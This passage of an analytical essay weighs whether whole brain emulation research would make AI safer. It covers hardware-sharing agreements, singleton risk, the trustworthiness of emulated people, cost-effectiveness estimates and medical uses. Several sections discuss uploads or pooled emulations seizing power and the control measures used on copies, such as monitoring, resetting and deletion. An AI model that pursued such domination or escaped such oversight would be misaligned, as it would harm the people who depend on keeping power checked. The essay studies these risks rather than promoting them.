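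Yudkowsky argued in 1999 that a group that refuses to upload anyone until everyone is ready will fall behind a "reckless researcher" who accepts no such limits. He expected an open AI project to be far ahead before the group had settled the details. Recent forecasts strengthen this objection, since AI will probably surpass people before emulation is possible. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* also predicts that additional hardware will help emulation less than it helps current AI methods. Its author hopes that emulations could speed up safety research if governments paused the more dangerous kinds of AI. A hardware pool would therefore have to be part of an agreement that also covered AI systems, or it would restrain only the people who had joined.

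If the group stayed ahead of everyone else, it could itself become a danger, because five equal members could rule the world together as easily as one could alone. Den Otter replied that anyone could join. The plan's other defence was that altruistic members would protect ordinary people, and the selfish ones would not risk a lethal fight over the issue. Yudkowsky thought the public would see through this. He caricatured the offer as asking people to help build a technology that its makers would then use to "reduce you to serfdom".

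The members would also have a reason to refuse newcomers. If five members shared enough hardware to run 50 copies, admitting a sixth would cut each member's share from 10 copies to about 8.3. Their shares wouldn't shrink if the newcomer brought enough hardware for ten more copies, but requiring this of every newcomer would exclude almost everyone. The incentive would be weaker if the public owned the hardware and the researchers could use it only temporarily.

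Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* raises similar concerns about centralising AI. It concludes that combining Western countries' AGI efforts would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it calls the question very uncertain. A hardware pool would have the same weakness if its members divided the hardware equally but answered to nobody else. Outside inspectors and public reports would help, as would giving non-members some of the keys needed to authorise new hardware.

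### Would ordinary law be enough?

Shulman's inspection teams could eventually produce a singleton as more superorganisms joined the agreement. Shulman sees some benefits in this, since a singleton could limit harmful competition. Groups of emulations competing to survive might adopt changes that made them more productive but risked insanity or altered values. Countries might abandon safety rules to avoid falling behind. Later, competing colonists might use almost all the resources they reached in space to spread faster, leaving little for anything worthwhile.

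A world of competing emulations could instead try to prevent these outcomes with ordinary laws. *Uploading*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that every large human society needs law enforcement because people don't share the same aims. Its author doubts that uploads could be trusted with superhuman power, which is a reason to limit what any of them can do. A singleton would put the most power in one place and leave nobody outside it to correct its mistakes. For a similar reason, *Alignment as uploading with more steps* describes a world of many competing emulations as more appealing than one AI company building a benevolent ruler.

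Ordinary deterrence works when authorities catch enough offenders to make most crimes unprofitable, but it assumes that society will still be there to punish them afterwards. As the earlier table shows, if one successful crime could win everything and detection is slow, no realistic penalty is large enough. Checking purchases wouldn't be enough either, since someone could buy hardware for a lawful business and later use it to run secret copies. The law would have to cover how people used large amounts of hardware as well as who owned it.

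Sharing hardware could work without making everyone equal. In the example, the four law-abiding researchers could restrain the defector because together they still had 60% of the hardware. A legal cap on the share that any owner or alliance could control might preserve that majority, much as competition law limits monopolies. Courts could then handle ordinary disputes over copying and wages, while inspectors concentrated on the few facilities large enough to threaten the balance.

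This would work less well between countries, because no world court could force a powerful state to obey. Countries would need a treaty with joint inspections, and the signatories would have to be strong enough together to stop a violator. Such a treaty could govern hardware without giving its inspectors control over anything else, so it need not lead to a world government. It would fail if one country had already gained more power than the rest combined, or if it became possible to run a dangerous mind on a few machines that no inspector could find.

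## Should emulation research be sped up to make AI safer?

Emulation research probably shouldn't be sped up to make AI safer, unless governments halt AI development for years. Emulations will most likely arrive after AGI, too late to make the first AGI systems safer, and partial progress toward emulation could help developers build more capable AI. There is a stronger case for mapping certain regions of the brain.

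### The appeal of starting with a person

AI developers have to give a system its goals, and nobody knows how to make sure that a very capable system has good ones. An emulation would start with the goals of the person scanned. 80,000 Hours adds that an emulation might be easier to interpret than other kinds of AI, because people have long experience of understanding one another.

The simplest plan is to copy a few trusted people, such as AI safety researchers, and run the copies during the most dangerous period of AI development. A more ambitious plan is to improve an emulation in small steps until it is superintelligent, checking after each step that its values are intact. Researchers could also study how human values work in an emulation and use what they learn to design AI. Salamon argues in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with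 Carl Shulman, that a world with emulations would not be a stable end state but might help people build safe AI.

Progress towards emulation may also be easier to check than progress towards safe AI. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* notes that ordinary people could run many tests on an emulated mouse and compare it with real mice. But such tests can't show how a person would behave after becoming far more intelligent than anyone else.

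Even safe emulations wouldn't remove the danger from AI, because people might go on to build something more capable. Society would then face two dangerous transitions instead of one. If AI alone carried a 20% risk of catastrophe and emulation a 10% risk, developing emulation first would lower the total risk only if the emulations then cut the risk from AI to below about 11%.

### Mapping the brain's drives

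Steven Byrnes doubts that anyone can emulate a brain without understanding it, but he still wants better brain maps. In his view, the cortex, striatum and cerebellum run large learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain the circuits behind innate drives such as hunger and compassion. If developers learn to copy the cortex first, they could build an AGI that learns as people do before they know how to make it care about anyone.

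In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes says that a few thousand distinctive groups of neurons produce the brain's drives. Researchers characterise about ten groups a year, so characterising them all would take centuries at that rate. A connectome would help researchers choose which groups to study first. He thinks it would reveal much less about how the cortex learns, which is already the subject of tens of thousands of papers.

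This is a good argument for mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem but a weaker one for emulating a whole brain. The argument also depends on AGI resembling the brain and arriving late enough for the maps to be useful. Byrnes hopes for a basic human connectome by around 2040 or 2050, more than a decade after many forecasters now expect AGI.

### Would the copy be trustworthy?

An emulation would have the original person's values only if it was accurate, and faulty update rules could alter its personality as well as its memory. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that uploading could easily produce someone who is "effectively drunk or insane", because small chemical changes can alter how people feel and think. Common antidepressants affect emotional responses, for example, and changing one amino acid in a single enzyme has a measurable effect on thinking. But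 patients who have lost large amounts of brain tissue can still talk and reason, so fluent conversation would be weak evidence that an emulation's personality was intact.

How long the copy must stay accurate depends on the work. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an advocate of genetic enhancement who wrote *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, discussed in one exchange emulations that behave like the original for only a limited time. He doubted that copies lasting half an hour could do the research needed to prevent an AI catastrophe, however many worked together. He thought five to ten hours was just about plausible and a month would probably be enough. One problem is that very short-lived copies couldn't tell good work from bad, so they would either pass on mistakes or reject almost everything.

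According to a former student's comment on *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that some conscious feelings depend on more than the connectome, and that human motivation depends on those feelings. If so, a copy of the wiring alone might want nothing. The argument relies on disputed claims about consciousness, and it would not apply to an emulation that also reproduced whatever else those feelings depend on.

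Even a perfect copy of a person might be no safer than a well-tested AI. The memo's author gives two reasons. The stronger one is that an emulation would live in circumstances no human has experienced, so a lifetime of good behaviour would be weaker evidence than usual of how the emulation would behave. The other is that developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person. This comparison is poor because an emulation would also run on a computer, and its builders could record every simulated spike. Developers could see the numbers inside either system without understanding them.

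Some precautions would also be wrong if emulations are conscious. Resetting copies, monitoring their thoughts and deleting those that misbehave would be abuse if done to a person. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that AI developers should avoid both creating systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. An emulated person has a particularly strong claim to that consideration.

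### Decent people with too much power

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, thinks an emulation would not be safe just because it is human. Laws and rough equality keep most people in check, but an emulation that upgraded itself faster than the others could escape both. History suggests that few autocrats have served their citizens well. Dearnaley considers uploading without aligned AI more dangerous than AI without uploading. He concludes that society would need an aligned superintelligence to police uploads, the reverse of what supporters of emulation propose.

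The historical evidence is weaker than it looks, because dictators are unusual people who sought power and were ruthless enough to get it. A project could choose someone kinder to emulate, but nobody knows how a kind person would behave with vastly more ability than everyone else. Agreements to share hardware would help only as long as the parties kept them.

This objection applies mainly to the plan to turn an emulation into a superintelligence. A single unmodified emulation, costing $40,000 an hour and running at no more than five times human speed, would have less power than many officials. Improving it would bring other risks. If a small chemical change can alter someone's personality, a change large enough to make them superintelligent could alter it much more, and the people checking the effects would be less intelligent than the mind they were checking.

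Benson-Tilsen accepts that power might corrupt an emulation. He still thinks an accurate one would be worth the risk, because he expects unaligned AGI to kill everyone.

### How partial success could speed up AI

Benson-Tilsen's objection is to the research that leads to emulation. His argument in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* goes roughly as follows:

1. Some parts and processes of the brain are much harder to scan or model than others.
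2. Researchers will therefore reproduce some of what makes brains intelligent long before they can emulate a person.
3. A complete emulation would be powerful, so some of the partial ones that precede it will be too.
4. AI developers will take the useful pieces and fill the gaps with machine learning.
5. The resulting AI will be more capable but won't have human values.
6. Most projects will stop partway, so the research does harm on average.

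Even an accurate long-term model of one neuron would count as a partial emulation. Benson-Tilsen thinks solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems in brain emulation would be quite bad.

The first two steps fit the history of the field, which has produced partial models of worms and flies. A commenter disputed the importance of the third, since AI companies are already improving their systems without help from brains. Benson-Tilsen replied that an emulation could be decisive only if it had some ability those systems lacked, and that a nearly finished one would already have put part of that ability into a computer. This reply is strong against anyone who wants to build a superintelligence from an emulation, but weaker against someone who wants a particular person's judgement or loyalty, which may involve no ability that AI lacks.

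The fourth step has less support. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* sorts the main advances in deep learning by how much they owed to neuroscience. Only two owed it a lot: the original idea of a neural network and convolutional networks, which are widely used for images. The paper estimates that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of AI progress, and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Spending that much on emulation would therefore bring AGI forward by about 0.03 × 0.07 × 365 = 0.8 days.

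Benson-Tilsen replies that developers have taken little from neuroscience because it has had little to offer them so far. He is right that average past progress is a poor guide to a project that comes close to succeeding. But this also means a project likely to stall early would probably do little harm.

He also suggests that someone could take an emulated mouse, enlarge its cortex and train the result without understanding how it works. This would be very inefficient, because a cortex enlarged to human scale would presumably be about as slow and expensive to run as a human emulation. Byrnes similarly points out that the fastest modern computer can't run *Pong*, the 1972 video game, in real time by simulating every transistor. To get an efficient AI from a brain, developers would need to find the algorithm that its circuits carry out. Research on how the cortex learns is therefore more dangerous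 than research that only records its wiring.

Some groups are already looking for that algorithm. According to Benson-Tilsen, a company called Flourish has raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists wants to collect data to help discover the brain's "core algorithm". He says another group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and funding. These groups make the fourth step more plausible but reduce the difference one more project would make.

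The fifth step is plausible because it is easier to train a system to be useful than to make it work internally as a person does. Such a system might act like a human for 30 seconds, then become less human as its artificial learning rules changed it. Eth (2017) reports Bostrom's view in *The technological landscape affecting artificial general intelligence* that AI loosely based on the brain is less safe than either an emulation or AI designed from scratch, partly because it would be messier than AI designed from scratch. Today's AI is also messy, so that difference may be smaller than it seemed when Bostrom was writing.

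A secret project might keep its findings from AI developers, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that one could stay secret for so many years. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively prefer open research, provided that people can secure the computers that run emulations. Openness might make the emulations safer, but it would also give AI developers every partial result.

Whether the research does harm on average depends on how likely a project is to finish. If partial results raised the risk of catastrophe by C and a finished emulation lowered it by B, the research would reduce risk on average only if the chance of finishing exceeded C/B. If C were one percentage point and B were ten, that chance would have to exceed 10%. Nobody has good estimates of C or B.

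Byrnes broadly agrees that a project to emulate people would do more harm than good by default, though he holds this view weakly and makes an exception for brain mapping. Carboncopies, by contrast, recommends emulation research as a hedge, because AGI may turn out to need insights from the human brain. If it does, the research could make AGI arrive sooner, which is a reason against it for anyone worried that AGI will arrive too soon.

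### What would $100 million buy?

The memo also estimates the benefit of funding emulation before AGI arrives. It assumes that emulations could help only if governments halted AI development once AI could do most of the remaining emulation research, and that producing an emulation would then take another 12 months. On these assumptions, early funding would save little of that time, because AI could soon redo most of the earlier work.

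| AGI arrives in | Other spending on emulation before then | Share of the total from an extra $100 million | Months saved by the whole field | Months saved by the extra $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 years | $250 million | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 years | $600 million | 15% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3% | 3 | 0.1 |

Saving time matters only if the halt collapses after the faster project would have finished but before the slower one would have. Let T be the number of months an emulation would take without the extra money, Δ the number of months the money saves, and h the chance per month that the halt collapses. The probability that the money makes the difference is

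V = e^(−h(T − Δ)) − e^(−hT) ≈ hΔe^(−hT)

In the approximation, hΔ is the chance of a collapse during the months saved, and e^(−hT) is the chance that the halt lasts long enough for those months to matter. The benefit is small if the halt is very stable, because hΔ is tiny and the slower project would finish in time anyway. It is also small if the halt is very fragile, because e^(−hT) is tiny and even the faster project would be too late. The benefit peaks at Δ/(eT) when h = 1/T, meaning the halt lasts T months on average. With Δ = 0.3 and T = 12, the peak is 0.9%.

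| Average length of the halt | Chance that it lasts 12 months | Chance that saving 0.3 months makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 14% | 0.7% |
| 12 months | 37% | 0.9% |
| 3 years | 72% | 0.6% |
| 10 years | 90% | 0.2% |

Since the halt is unlikely to be exactly the ideal length, the author uses 0.3%. The model then multiplies this by a 10% chance that emulations would be useful at all, a 10% chance that a halt is politically possible, and a cut of ten percentage points in existential risk if the emulations arrive in time:

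0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003

So $100 million would have about a three-in-a-million chance of preventing an existential catastrophe. The author concludes that this is probably not cost-effective. Smaller grants do better per dollar, and one of $10 million might be worthwhile. It would save 0.15 months, half as much as $100 million would, whereas $1 billion would save only 0.5 months.

The formula for the halt has a limited effect on the result, since even the ideal value of h would only triple it. The guesses about how useful emulations would be and how much early work would survive matter more, because either could be wrong by a factor of ten. For example, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and help show which data and brain structures a model needs.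 If this saved a later project one two-month round of testing on mice, the benefit would be nearly seven times as large. But AI that could do the research might learn the same things from flies in a few weeks.

The memo calls the 0.8-day acceleration of AI negligible, but the benefit is also tiny, a three-in-a-million reduction in the risk of catastrophe. If an extra year of preparation for AGI would cut that risk by just 0.14 percentage points, losing 0.8 days would cancel out the benefit. Anyone who thinks an extra year would cut it by more should conclude, from the memo's own numbers, that the $100 million would do more harm than good. The inputs are too rough to settle the matter, but they don't justify ignoring the acceleration.

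### If AI development stops for a long time

Funding would do more if governments halted AI at its present level. People would have to do most of the research themselves, and more capable AI would not soon make their early work obsolete. Suppose $1 billion shortened a 20-year programme by two years, and the halt had a 5% chance of collapsing each year. The chance that the money made the difference would be

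e^(−0.05 × 18) − e^(−0.05 × 20) = 3.9%

With the memo's other guesses unchanged, the benefit would be nearly eight times its estimate for a grant of that size. The two-year saving is only an illustration, but it shows how much the case for funding depends on the kind of halt.

One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post argues that funding emulation would be the safest step after a ban on AGI research. Benson-Tilsen replies that emulation research is AGI research. Emulation projects would keep producing theoretical results that need little computing power, and regulators would find such work hard to track. A leak of these results could matter more during a halt, when developers had few other ways to make progress, although a ban on large training runs would make the results harder to exploit. A halt intended to leave time for emulation might therefore need to restrict research on how the cortex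 learns, which emulation requires.

80,000 Hours is unsure whether speeding up emulation would be good overall. It thinks the work could be extremely valuable if other forms of AI are very dangerous and the research makes emulation substantially more likely to arrive first. On current forecasts, emulation would also need a long halt in other AI development to arrive first. 80,000 Hours is more confident that research on how to govern emulations could be important.

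### Medicine and neuroscience

Researchers also have reasons unrelated to AI safety for mapping and modeling brains. Zanichelli and colleagues want accurate emulations so that scientists can study how neural activity produces thought, disease and perhaps consciousness, with more control than living brains allow. Jeffrey Brown II told the McGovern Institute that serious work on emulation could be tremendously valuable for neuroscience. He also worries that people could harm themselves by giving up their health or agency to create a digital model that isn't really them.

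Partial success is enough for many of these purposes. A model of one brain region could help explain a disease even if nobody emulated a whole person, and it would still be useful after AGI arrived. A commenter on *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that the same neuroscience could lead to fast brain-computer interfaces long before emulation, and that these might help with AI alignment too.

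There is less reason to hurry towards emulating people. One participant in the discussion of Benson-Tilsen's post is interested in emulation mainly as a way to revive people whose brains have been preserved, and doesn't expect it until after major AI transitions. That use can wait, because the brains are already preserved. Funders who want the medical benefits but share Benson-Tilsen's worry could support wiring maps, disease models and studies of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and be more cautious about work on how the cortex learns.
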